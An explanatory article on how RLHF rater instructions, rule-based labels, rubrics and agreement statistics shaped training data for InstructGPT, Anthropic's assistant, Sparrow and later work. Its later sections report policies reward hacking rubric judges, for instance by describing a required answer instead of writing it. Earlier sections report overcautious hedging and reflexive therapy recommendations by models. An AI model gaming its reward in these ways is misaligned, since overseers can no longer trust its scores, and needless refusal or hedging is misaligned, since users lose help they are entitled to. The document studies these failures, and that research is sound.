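There are several possible reasons. Most of the data came from Mechanical Turk workers, who earned nothing extra for time spent checking. The warnings were on a linked page that some workers may not have opened. Anthropic may also have added the warnings after noticing the problem. Whatever the reason, the request to fact-check is poor evidence that raters checked the responses they chose.

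Anthropic's preference model had a related weakness. The researchers tested it on a separate set of comparisons and found three where it confidently preferred a sophisticated but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, a question about how US presidential elections work, it strongly favoured an answer that claimed to come from a Google search and gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. Bai and colleagues point out that people had written these responses, whereas the model had trained only on text from language models, which may be why it failed. Raters who rewarded confident claims without checking them could also have contributed.

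On Slack, the researchers also suggested topics and ways to judge the answers. Select workers could ask for a very short or very long response and reward the model for complying. When red-teaming, they could ask for vital information and treat factual mistakes as harmful. The general group, which mostly did red-teaming, was not part of these exchanges. Two workers doing the same red-teaming task could therefore have disagreed about whether a factual error counted as harm.

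### Choosing the worse response

Anthropic's red-teamers picked the more harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from that response. This let them fully trick and exploit the model, which was useful for Anthropic's other research on harmful behaviour. In early trials, some raters got confused and often made errors when they had to provoke harm but choose the less harmful response.

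With only two responses, picking the worse one also identifies the better one, so reversing the label loses no information about that pair. The difficulty comes from how the conversation continues.

Suppose a red-teamer asks for help robbing a bank. Response A refuses and explains why, while response B suggests a time of day when the bank is quiet. The rater picks B, and the next message asks which entrance to use. Both new responses follow an answer that has already helped with the robbery. The dataset will contain no example of what a good assistant should do after refusing, when the user argues, pleads or changes the story.

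Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. But the model mostly learned from their data what to avoid. A flat refusal was enough for a high harmlessness score and was easier to learn than being helpful.

Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to training too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also planned to have future red-teamers choose the best response, and recognised that this would need clearer instructions.

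Their explanation is plausible, but they did not compare two datasets that differed only in whether raters chose the worse or the better response. Much of the problem could have arisen under either instruction because refusing is easy to learn.

### One request under different instructions

Suppose a user asks for a five-star review of their physiotherapy clinic, written as if by a patient whose back pain has gone. Response A is a vivid review by an invented patient. Response B explains that a fake review could mislead people who need treatment, and offers a message asking real patients for reviews.

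| Instructions | Response that training or evaluation would favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training data | A | It does what the user asked, and helpfulness comes first |
| OpenAI, final evaluation | B | An invented recovery is hard to call a slight untruth, and the subject is medical |
| Anthropic, helpfulness task | A or B | The assistant should refuse "highly inappropriate" requests, and the rater decides whether this is one |
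| Anthropic, red-teaming task | B | The rater picks A as more harmful, and Anthropic reverses the label |

If the business were a café, OpenAI's evaluation rules would no longer give a clear answer. A café review is not high-stakes, and A is much more helpful to the user, so the choice depends on whether the rater considers the untruth slight. A rater who thinks nobody takes café reviews seriously will pick A, while one who sees the review as fraud will pick B. An undecided rater might turn to the customer-assistant question, which would favour A because the user wants a review and only other people would be misled.

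A rater with settled views on fake reviews could still give different answers in the first two rows just by following the instructions. The data would include which response won but not which criterion decided it, so anyone who combines comparisons from several projects would be training on such contradictions without seeing them.

### When raters reward caution

InstructGPT sometimes hedged when it should have given a direct answer. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the density of the ball. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had instructed raters to reward epistemic humility (admitting what one does not know), which may have led raters to reward hedging in general.

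An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose half the questions are open and half have a clear answer, and raters prefer a hedged response 80% of the time on open questions and 40% of the time on clear ones. Across all questions, the hedged response wins 60% of the time. A reward model that cannot distinguish the two kinds will therefore score hedged responses higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, on every question. The policy will learn to hedge on clear questions too, although raters usually preferred a direct answer to those.

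A better reward model could learn when hedging is appropriate, but only if the data contain enough comparisons between a hedged and a direct response to a clear question. Ouyang and colleagues thought that having people search for the model's mistakes could greatly reduce unnecessary hedging. They did not test whether changing the instruction would reduce it, and wrote that the effect of different instructions needed more study.

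In its published evaluation instructions, OpenAI warned raters against false uncertainty. In the Clinton example, it told them that answering "It's not totally clear" would be wrong because the response should reject the premise.

InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When a user asked why it was important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of prompts with false premises in the training data. Anthropic's Slack message encouraged workers to write such prompts, for instance by asking why machine screws belong in a pot of pasta. When raters write the prompts, their instructions can also determine which mistakes the model has a chance to learn from.

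Anthropic likewise asked its raters to favour "appropriately humble" answers and, on sensitive questions, answers that recommended expert advice. This may have made its early models more likely to suggest therapy, although Bai and colleagues attributed that tendency to the balance between the two kinds of training data.

### Detailed or loose guidance

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for collecting labels. The purpose of a prescriptive project is to have every rater apply one standard, set out in the guidelines, while the purpose of a descriptive project is to record what raters themselves believe. A social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive labels, and a researcher studying how views of hate speech differ needs descriptive ones.

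To show the contrast, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20. Each group judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, corrects agreement for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
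| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The first group's 74% agreement was not far above the 67% or so expected by chance, which is implied by its kappa of 0.20. Detailed guidelines raised agreement by about 20 percentage points, but a short definition made no real difference. People who had only the definition seem to have relied on their own views.

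The experiment suggests that a brief pop-up like Anthropic's would do little to make raters consistent. It doesn't show that OpenAI's longer instructions would produce close to 94% agreement, because guidelines can specify in some detail which posts count as hate speech but can't specify which of two poems is better. OpenAI's raters had to weigh several criteria across many kinds of tasks, and OpenAI told them to use their best judgement when the rules didn't cover a case.

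Besides making labels more consistent, detailed guidance lets others read the standard and object to it, as with the 2,000-mile flight. It also makes disagreement useful for quality control, since disagreement indicates that either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. But someone has to decide whose standard to write down, and raters need time to learn it. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines can leave out minority views, and that raters' biases can persist even when the guidelines are explicit.

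Loose guidance is cheaper, can pick up considerations the researchers had not thought of, and avoids presenting their preferences as everyone's. But learning how opinions are distributed requires many people to judge the same item, dozens if not hundreds according to Röttger and colleagues. Anthropic usually had one person judge each comparison, and about 20 people supplied most of its data, so it could not tell a widely held view from one worker's habit.

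Anthropic's project also didn't fit neatly into either category. Its researchers let raters interpret the task for themselves, but described the 63% agreement between raters and researchers as poor. Low agreement would be a fault if raters were supposed to reproduce the researchers' judgements, but not if some disagreement was intended because raters were supposed to contribute their own.

The wording of instructions can change a great deal when people adapt them. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, based his guidance for rating chatbot responses partly on OpenAI's, but defined "helpful" as whatever the rater personally found more useful. OpenAI's definition referred to the user's intention, so raters had to judge what someone else wanted rather than report their own preference.

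### What the instructions ask raters to be

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers should first decide why a rater's judgement should count. Raters may extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, if they represent the population and the developers have agreed to let them decide.

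The right wording depends on the raters' role. Asking which response best fits company policy suits raters who extend the developers' judgement. Asking whether most people would find a response offensive treats raters as evidence of public opinion. Asking whether the system should be able to produce the response at all gives raters a say in the decision.

OpenAI's instructions mixed these roles. OpenAI screened raters by their agreement with researchers and gave them its own definitions, which fits the extension role. But in the customer-assistant question, it asked what they would personally rather receive. It is unclear whether an answer that differed from the researchers' expectations should have counted as a mistake. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a representative group of raters, so a claim to authority would have been weak.

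Giving raters loose instructions also assumes that they have a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often don't, and may form a preference on the spot from cues in the question. In two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some close majorities might flip just because fewer raters remain. But the researchers also found that the inconsistency leaned in one direction, so collecting more labels of the same kind would not average it out.

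Experiments confirm that training and wording can change what people choose, at least outside chat. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a simple driving game in which each move loses a point, a coin earns one and reaching the goal earns 50. People compared short clips of play. The player might score more points in one clip but make better decisions in the other, so people's choices depend on what they think they are judging.

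Training people to judge by one of these standards brought their choices close to it. Changing only the question had a weaker effect, significant for only some standards and settings. Training didn't always carry over to a new setting, where people's choices no longer followed one of the standards, possibly because the task had tired them. Conversations with an assistant have no points system, so teaching a standard or checking that raters had followed it would be harder there.

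Longer guidelines may be less useful when a language model does the rating. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, had language models score responses one at a time from 0 to 9. It recommends this simple method over pairwise comparisons and fine-grained guidelines. The finding doesn't transfer directly to people, who struggled to score responses consistently in OpenAI's early experiments.

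For conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends guidelines written for a specific policy and labels for individual rules. Coyne also suggests splitting the task so that each part can have its own raters and wording. The fake clinic review would then need at least two labels. People with relevant knowledge could judge whether it would mislead patients, and someone with the authority to set policy could decide whether the assistant should write it anyway.

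## Asking about specific rules instead of overall quality

DeepMind had already split rating into two tasks in 2022. Sparrow's raters chose the best response in one, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's raters did, and in the other judged whether Sparrow had broken one particular rule. Glaese and colleagues wanted to see which kinds of failure remained, train a classifier to detect them, and direct raters towards problems for which data was scarce.

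### Sparrow's rules and the two rater tasks

| Category | Number of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 2 | Don't make harmful generalisations about groups of people |
| Hate and harassment | 5 | Don't make threats |
| Posing as a human | 4 | Don't claim to have feelings or opinions |
| Misinformation | 7 | Don't offer financial advice, though general questions about investment are fine |
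| Helpfulness | 4 | Don't repeat yourself unnecessarily |
| General harm | 1 | Don't make statements that could be considered harmful |

Most of the helpfulness rules came from mistakes the researchers had seen in an early version of Sparrow. That version rarely produced harmful language unless a user provoked it, so they drew the harm rules from published research and then looked for cases where the model broke them. An in-house legal expert helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice. The researchers added the general harm rule only for an experiment. They wanted a representative set of rules to test the method and did not try to cover every harm.

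Each rule is short and makes sense on its own, because raters considered a different rule for each dialogue and had to grasp it quickly.

In the preference task, a model wrote both sides of the dialogue, so raters sometimes chose the best user message, and the dialogue continued from that message. Before choosing between Sparrow's responses, they answered narrower questions about each one, such as whether it was plausible and whether the accompanying web passage supported it.

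In the adversarial task, raters tried to make Sparrow break one named rule and then judged the result on a five-point scale: definitely break, probably break, unsure, probably follow or definitely follow.

Raters who were given a specific rule were more likely to provoke a violation of it than raters who were looking for harm in general. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which few people seem to think of as a harm, even though the instructions for the general task listed it.

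### The agreement experiment

Glaese and colleagues tested whether specific questions also produce more consistent answers. They collected 1,078 dialogues with a version of Sparrow that they had prompted but not yet trained. In 538 dialogues, raters tried to make it break one specific rule, and in the other 540 they tried to provoke any kind of harm. Different raters then judged all the dialogues against all the rules, with two people for each rule.

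The researchers reduced the five-point scale to two values. "Definitely break" and "probably break" became "break", the two opposite answers became "follow", and "unsure" answers were discarded. They then merged the answers on specific harm rules into a single answer that recorded whether any of those rules was broken. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for this merged answer (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general harm rule (0.29 to 0.46).

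If raters answered "break" 25% of the time on both questions (an assumed figure), two random answers would differ 37.5% of the time. An alpha of 0.53 would then mean that raters differed on about 18% of dialogues, and an alpha of 0.37 would mean about 24%. The improvement is real but modest. Discarding "unsure" answers probably overstates agreement on both questions, since it removes some of the hardest cases.

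The merged answer is also not quite comparable to the general one. If one rater sees an insult and another sees an attack on someone's identity, they disagree about both rules but agree that Sparrow broke one. To avoid fatigue, no rater judged a dialogue against more than five rules. There are eleven specific harm rules even without the misinformation rules, so each merged answer must have combined judgments from several people, while one person could answer the general question. Some of the difference in alpha could come from this pooling.

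The results for individual rules show more clearly whether specific wording helps, and they are mixed. Agreement on the general harm rule was middling compared with the other rules, and agreement was low on subtle rules such as the one against microaggressions. Raters applying that rule had to judge whether a statement communicates bias "in subtle ways", wording that leaves the difficult part of the judgement to them. Glaese and colleagues suggest that better instructions, more training or a debate about the dialogue might help.

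*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) is a more recent example of the same problem. A researcher who had not worked directly with the participants applied the finished criteria to images. Agreement with the other annotator varied a lot between artifacts and was particularly low for the guide cane. Some criteria turned out to be underspecified, although the team had written them for these particular objects.

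### Learning from rule labels

DeepMind's classifier takes a dialogue and the text of one rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule. To estimate whether Sparrow broke any rule, the researchers ran the classifier on every rule and took the highest probability. They compared this method with a general classifier that took only the dialogue and gave a single probability.

Their measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen dialogue with a violation than to a randomly chosen dialogue without one. A classifier that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

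| Training data | AUC, one rule at a time | AUC, general classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half of it | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The rule-by-rule classifier did better with half the data than the general one did with all of it. Needing less data matters when the conversations collected may distress the people who write and read them.

The researchers trained both classifiers on 70% of the 538 dialogues that targeted specific rules and tested them on the other 30%. Both used raters' answers about specific rules, which the researchers merged into a single label for the general classifier. The experiment therefore shows that it helps to tell a model which rule a dialogue broke, but it doesn't test labels from people who answered the general question. Some of the gap may also come from the classifiers' different designs. The rule-by-rule classifier answered a written yes-or-no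 question, which draws on what the language model had already learned about words like "threatening", while the general one had a newly added output layer. The test set was small, at about 160 dialogues.

Merging many answers into one label can also make that label less accurate. The researchers counted a rule as broken if at least one of its two raters said so. Suppose two people each judge a harmless dialogue against ten rules, with a 2% chance of a mistaken "break" on every judgement. At least one of the 20 judgements would be mistaken in 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%, of such dialogues, and each of those dialogues would get the wrong label. Keeping the answers separate limits the effect of a mistake, because an error about insults then affects only what the classifier learns about insults.

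### What the rules cost and what they miss

Judging 1,078 dialogues twice against each of ten rules takes 21,560 judgements, compared with 2,156 for one general question. DeepMind checked every dialogue against all ten rules only for the experiment. Its full rule dataset had about two ratings per dialogue, so raters never checked most dialogues against most of the rules.

Some harms fell outside the rules. Glaese and colleagues searched the dialogues from the general harm task (540 in one part of their paper, 566 in another) and found 36 in which raters had noticed harm without agreeing on a specific rule. One of the researchers confirmed that 19 of these showed a new kind of harm. In one, Sparrow pretended to reveal a husband's private search history. In others, it failed to refer suicidal people to a helpline. Some were milder, such as recommending white lies. Nineteen is a minimum, since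 the search would have missed harms that no rater noticed. A general question is still useful for catching harms that the rules don't cover, even if people answer it less consistently.

Many of the people who chose the best responses had never done either of the rule tasks, so they could have preferred a confident diagnosis without knowing that Sparrow was not supposed to give medical advice. When the researchers trained a model on preferences alone, people liked its responses more, but it broke more rules. Adding the rule scores to the reward reduced the violations.

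The way Sparrow combined the two kinds of score made this conflict important. At its best setting it generated eight candidate responses and showed the one with the highest value of

σ(r − r̄) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where r is the response's preference score, r̄ is the average preference score, and each p is the estimated probability that the response follows one of the n rules. Suppose there are 20 rules and a response of average appeal has a probability of 0.98 on all of them. Its value is 0.5 × 0.98, or 0.49. A second response almost certainly breaks one rule, with a probability of 0.1, but has 0.98 on the rest. The rule part of its value falls only to 0.87. It will still win if its preference score is about 0.25 higher, which corresponds to raters choosing it over the first response 56% of the time. A slight preference for rule-breaking answers could therefore outweigh a clear violation.

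The final model broke the rule being tested in 8% of adversarial conversations, but training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected that the causes were uninformed preference raters, web searches that turned up convincing support for bad answers, and a shortage of data on these rules. A shortage of data is plausible for insults, which had 562 ratings, but less so for medical advice, which had 1,168, because the rule on financial advice had only 1,013 and is not among the five.

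Separate rule labels make such problems easier to fix, because developers can give one rule more weight, or change what happens when two rules conflict, without relabeling the data.

### Separating helpfulness from safety

A project can also split the judgement into two parts. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers label each response as safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm. The workers then compared responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and treated the two questions as independent. For comparison, the team also collected single overall preferences on responses from the same round of the project.

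| Question | Agreement among crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| Which response is more helpful? | 69.00% |
| Which response is safer? | 66.53% |
| Which response is better overall? | 61.65% |

If we again assume that two raters either both recognise the better response or both guess, they would recognise it in 38% of comparisons for helpfulness, 33% for safety and 23% for overall quality. The improvement from asking about helpfulness and safety separately is therefore larger than it appears from the raw percentages. In spot checks of 10% of the data, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the combined ones.

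Raters who compare responses on each quality separately don't have to weigh one quality against another. For example, when a user requests dangerous instructions, response A might comply and response B refuse. Two raters can agree that A follows the request better and that B is safer, but disagree about which is better overall because they weigh the two qualities differently. If agreement on one question were independent of agreement on the other, two raters would give the same pair of answers only 46% of the time (0.69 × 0.6653).

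Someone still has to make the trade-off. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a "cost model" on the safety labels. They then trained the policy to maximise

average reward − λ × average cost,

where λ is a weight that changes during training. It rises when the average cost exceeds a limit set by the researchers and falls when the policy is safe enough. The decision about how much helpfulness to give up for safety therefore passed from the crowdworkers to the researchers. This makes the decision explicit and easy to change, but the disagreement between the crowdworkers has not gone away.

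After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of responses to the team's test prompts harmful, down from 53.08%. A policy trained on the combined labels instead became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less. That is some evidence for separate labels, though the two policies were also rewarded differently during training. Dai and colleagues also tried replacing the cost model with the output of a safety classifier, an approach they attribute to Sparrow, but this reduced harm much less. Information about which of two unsafe responses is worse seems to help a policy improve, even before it can produce a safe one.

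### Better labels or an easier question?

Higher agreement is useful if the narrower question still captures what the project cares about. Two raters would agree almost perfectly on which of two responses is longer, but a model trained on their answers would only learn to write longer responses. If a Sparrow dialogue were harmful in a new way that the rules didn't cover, two raters could correctly agree that it broke no rule, and their answers would still count as agreement when alpha is calculated.

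The evidence that specific questions improve labels doesn't show whether a narrower question loses something important. DeepMind tested its classifiers on whether any specific rule was broken, so the rules themselves were the standard. In *Safe RLHF*, the researchers who approved more of the separate labels judged them against their own guidelines. A better test would use a standard that comes from neither way of asking.

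In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and asked 51 lawyers to evaluate them. For some tasks, a lawyer scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that legal experts had written for that task. For others, the lawyer chose the better of two answers. The direct choices matched the intended order of quality 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the rubric scores. They took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for rubric scoring. In about three quarters of cases, answers of different quality got the same score on a given criterion.

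Length may explain much of this result. The higher-quality answer was longer in 99.3% of the original pairs. When the team rewrote the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, lawyers chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. Yang and colleagues estimate that without the effect of length, lawyers would have chosen it about 57% of the time, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. But length can reflect careful analysis, and the rewriting may have changed more than the length. The study is a good reason not to assume that criteria produce better labels, but it doesn't show that overall choices do.

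*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that experts judged images more consistently when comparing two than when scoring each one, which fits OpenAI's early trouble with absolute scores. The difference in consistency was largest for overall quality and smallest for colour. In Sparrow's rule task, people judged one dialogue at a time. This may work better for a clear rule, such as the one on financial advice, than for a vague one, such as the one on microaggressions.

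### Rubrics and checklists as rewards

In 2025 and 2026, many researchers have gone further and used lists of criteria as the reward itself. A language model usually checks the criteria, so the method needs no human judgement for each response. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every medical or scientific prompt its own list of 7 to 20 criteria. In one version the reward is

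sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of all the weights.

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a common mistake, or "pitfall", had a weight of 0.9. Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a fever, and the rubric has one criterion of each kind: tell the parent to see a doctor urgently (essential), explain how to take a temperature (important), be reassuring (optional) and don't recommend aspirin, which can be dangerous for children (pitfall). A response that meets the first three criteria but recommends aspirin gets 2.0 ÷ 2.9, or 0.69. A short response that only sends the parent to a doctor and doesn't mention aspirin gets 1.9 ÷ 2.9, or 0.66, so training would favor the dangerous response.

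Gunjal and colleagues also found that fixed weights could be brittle. Their best version showed the judge the whole list of criteria but asked for one overall score from 1 to 10. It beat a judge with no list by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. The criteria seem to have been most useful as a guide to an overall judgement, which is closer to OpenAI's 2022 instructions than to Sparrow's separate questions. One generic list for all prompts did worse than lists for individual prompts, because it missed what each prompt required.

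Labels for separate criteria record the reasons that a choice between responses leaves out, and still show which response scores higher, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. They also require more judgments. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, reduce the number by estimating which criteria reveal the most about quality and checking fewer criteria.

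Policies can also learn to satisfy a list without giving better answers. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), models sometimes described the required response instead of writing it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this problem by having three stronger models check the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied. With a weak judge on medical prompts, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

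A better judge solved only part of the problem. Strong models preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded particular content and did not cover other faults, much as Sparrow's rules left out some harms. The rubrics' omissions did more damage than Sparrow's because the policy was trained directly on the rubrics.

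Some remedies make a list of criteria harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. Neither approach guarantees that the list includes every important criterion.

Other projects use overall preferences to find what the criteria miss. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write criteria that reproduce experts' choices between research reports. It predicted 65.68% of those choices, while the experts agreed with each other on 71.4%. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of responses during training and turns newly noticed faults or strengths into extra criteria. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone. In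 DeepMind's similar search for new harms, raters first noticed that something was wrong, and the researchers then looked for the missing rule.

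## Measuring agreement and comparing the reported figures

The three projects each reported how often two people preferred the same response, but they compared different people and calculated agreement differently.

Two earlier OpenAI projects are useful for comparison. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) measured agreement on summaries of Reddit posts, and Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) measured it for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references.

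| Project | People compared | Options | Ties | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Training raters with each other | 4 to 9, ranked | – | – | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| InstructGPT | Held-out labelers with each other | Several, ranked | – | – | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| Anthropic's assistant | Researchers with raters | 2 | Dataset omits the weakest preferences | About 320 | About 63% |
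| Sparrow | Raters with each other | 3 | Discarded | – | 67% (alpha 0.44) |
| Summarisation, 2020 | Raters with researchers | 2 | Discarded | – | 77 ± 2% |
| Summarisation, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 2 | Discarded | – | 73 ± 4% |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Raters with researchers | 2 | Tie against a choice counts as half | About 100 | 74% |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Raters with each other | 2 | Tie against a choice counts as half | About 100 | 73% |

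A dash means that the researchers gave no number or rule alongside the figure.

### What the 70–75% summary gets wrong

Only InstructGPT's training raters agreed at a rate within the 70–75% range sometimes quoted for all three projects. Its held-out labelers agreed more often. Anthropic's figure is 63%, and it compares raters with researchers, not with each other. Sparrow's is 67%, but its raters had three options, so they would have agreed less often by guessing.

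The summary fits OpenAI's projects better. Both WebGPT figures fall within the range, and Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in their training data. People may have first used the summary to describe OpenAI's work and later applied it to the other companies, but this is a guess. A range of 63–77% would cover every row of the table, but it would still combine figures for different groups of people and different numbers of options.

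The 77% figure from 2020 comes only from comparisons between summaries by a single model. The researchers chose these comparisons because they had labelled more of them than of any other kind. Across the whole training dataset, they estimated that raters agreed with them 73% of the time.

The margins of error aren't directly comparable either. Ouyang and colleagues used 95% confidence intervals, while Stiennon and colleagues used one standard error, which is about half as wide. Ouyang and colleagues quoted the agreement among the summarisation researchers as 73 ± 4% beside their own results, but as a 95% interval it would be roughly 73 ± 8%. The 2020 figures also don't show that raters agreed with the researchers more than the researchers agreed with each other, because the difference is four points and its standard error is about 4.5 points.

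Bai and colleagues gave no margin of error for their 63% agreement figure. If the 320 comparisons were independent, the margin would be about five percentage points either way, or 58% to 68%. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their preference model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Agreement on the full test set might therefore have been somewhat higher.

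### Rankings, ties and close calls

InstructGPT's raters ranked several responses, and there is more than one way to measure how well two rankings agree. Suppose one rater ranks four responses A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D. They agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%, but disagree about which response is best. Two raters who ranked four responses at random would agree, on average, on 50% of pairs, 25% of first choices and 4% of complete rankings.

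Ouyang and colleagues don't say whether their 72.6% agreement rate is for pairs or first choices. They probably counted pairs, because they trained their reward model on pairs and compared the rate with a figure from two-way comparisons. If they counted first choices instead, 72.6% would be a much stronger result.

They also don't give the number of comparisons, but the margins of error provide a clue. For an agreement rate p and a 95% margin h, the number of independent comparisons is approximately

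n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h².

This gives about 3,400 pairs for the training raters and 4,000 for the held-out labelers. A ranking of six responses contains 15 pairs, so 3,400 pairs could come from fewer than 230 prompts. Pairs from the same prompt tend to be similarly easy or hard to judge. If the researchers treated them as independent, the published margins understate the uncertainty.

Ties can change the result even more. Suppose two raters judge 100 comparisons. They both choose a response in 80 of them, and choose the same one in 58 of those 80. In another 16, one rater marks a tie and the other chooses a response. In the last four, both mark a tie.

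| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out every comparison with a tie | 58 ÷ 80 | 72.5% |
| Count a tie against a choice as half a match | (58 + 8 + 4) ÷ 100 | 70% |
| Count a tie against a choice as a mismatch | (58 + 4) ÷ 100 | 62% |

The same judgements can give an agreement figure from 62% to 72.5%, depending on the method. DeepMind and the summarisation project used the first method, and WebGPT used the second. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's raters to mark ties when responses were of similar quality, and dropped the ties before training the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues don't say how they treated ties when calculating agreement.

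Glaese and colleagues discarded ties but don't say how many there were. Discarding them would hardly matter if raters marked a tie in 5% of cases, but if they did so in 30%, the 67% would describe only the comparisons where both raters had a clear favourite.

Anthropic removed close calls differently, by leaving the weakest preferences out of its dataset. The researchers took their 320 examples from that dataset, so the sample should contain no comparisons that the original rater found nearly equal. If such comparisons had made up a fifth of the total, and researchers had agreed with the rater on half of them, agreement would have been about 60% instead of 63%. The filter should have raised Anthropic's figure, so it can't explain why the figure was so low.

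### How similar the responses were

Two raters will usually agree when one response answers the question and the other is nonsense, but less often when both are competent answers from the same model. In the 2020 summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, between a model's summary and one written by a person, and on about 65% of the hardest, between two summaries sampled from one trained policy.

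The mix of easy and hard comparisons can therefore change the overall figure even if the judges stay the same. These researchers would have agreed 68% of the time if 80% of the comparisons had been hard, and 77% of the time if only 20% had been. That nine-point difference is almost as large as the gap between Anthropic's figure and the one for InstructGPT's training raters.

Anthropic's responses may have been especially hard to tell apart. The 320 examples came from its static dataset, in which an early preference model had selected the responses for a little over half of the helpfulness comparisons. Two responses selected this way are probably closer in quality than two chosen at random. Bai and colleagues expected the best responses to become harder to identify as quality improved, and their preference models were less accurate when both responses had high scores. They noted that a shortage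 of very good responses in the training data could also have contributed.

In DeepMind's evaluation, by contrast, raters compared a version of Sparrow with two simpler versions of the same language model, one that always searched the web and one that never did. Raters could see the evidence a response relied on, so the differences between options were often obvious. This could make the choice easier if most raters valued evidence, or harder if they disagreed about whether a question needed it.

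The people whose judgments were compared also had different information. Anthropic's raters wrote the user's side of the conversation and knew what they had wanted, while the researchers had to infer it from the text. For example, a rater who asked for dinner ideas might have preferred the response with a recipe for the ingredients in their kitchen, but a researcher could not have known what those ingredients were. InstructGPT's raters usually judged prompts from customers, so both raters in a comparison had to guess what the customer wanted.

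It is also unclear how often Anthropic's raters would have agreed with each other. In the summarisation project's main evaluations, raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, and with researchers just as often. But OpenAI had trained those raters to judge as the researchers did, and Anthropic mostly hadn't trained its own raters this way. If Anthropic's raters shared preferences that its researchers didn't, the raters could have agreed with each other much more than 63% of the time.

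The text accompanying the 63% figure doesn't say how many researchers took part or how many of the 320 examples came from red-teaming. The share of red-teaming examples could affect the figure, because raters may agree more often about which response gives instructions for a crime than about which gives better career advice.

### Correcting for chance

A standard formula puts agreement rates on nearly the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, as long as the dataset is large and both judges choose each option about equally often. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which presents a large dataset of classified web pages, gives it as

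κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

For InstructGPT's training raters, chance agreement on pairs is 50%, so the corrected figure is (0.726 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.45. The table gives the corrected figures for the other projects, again assuming that every option is equally likely to win.

| Figure | Agreement by chance | Corrected agreement |
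|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training raters: 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT, held-out labelers: 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
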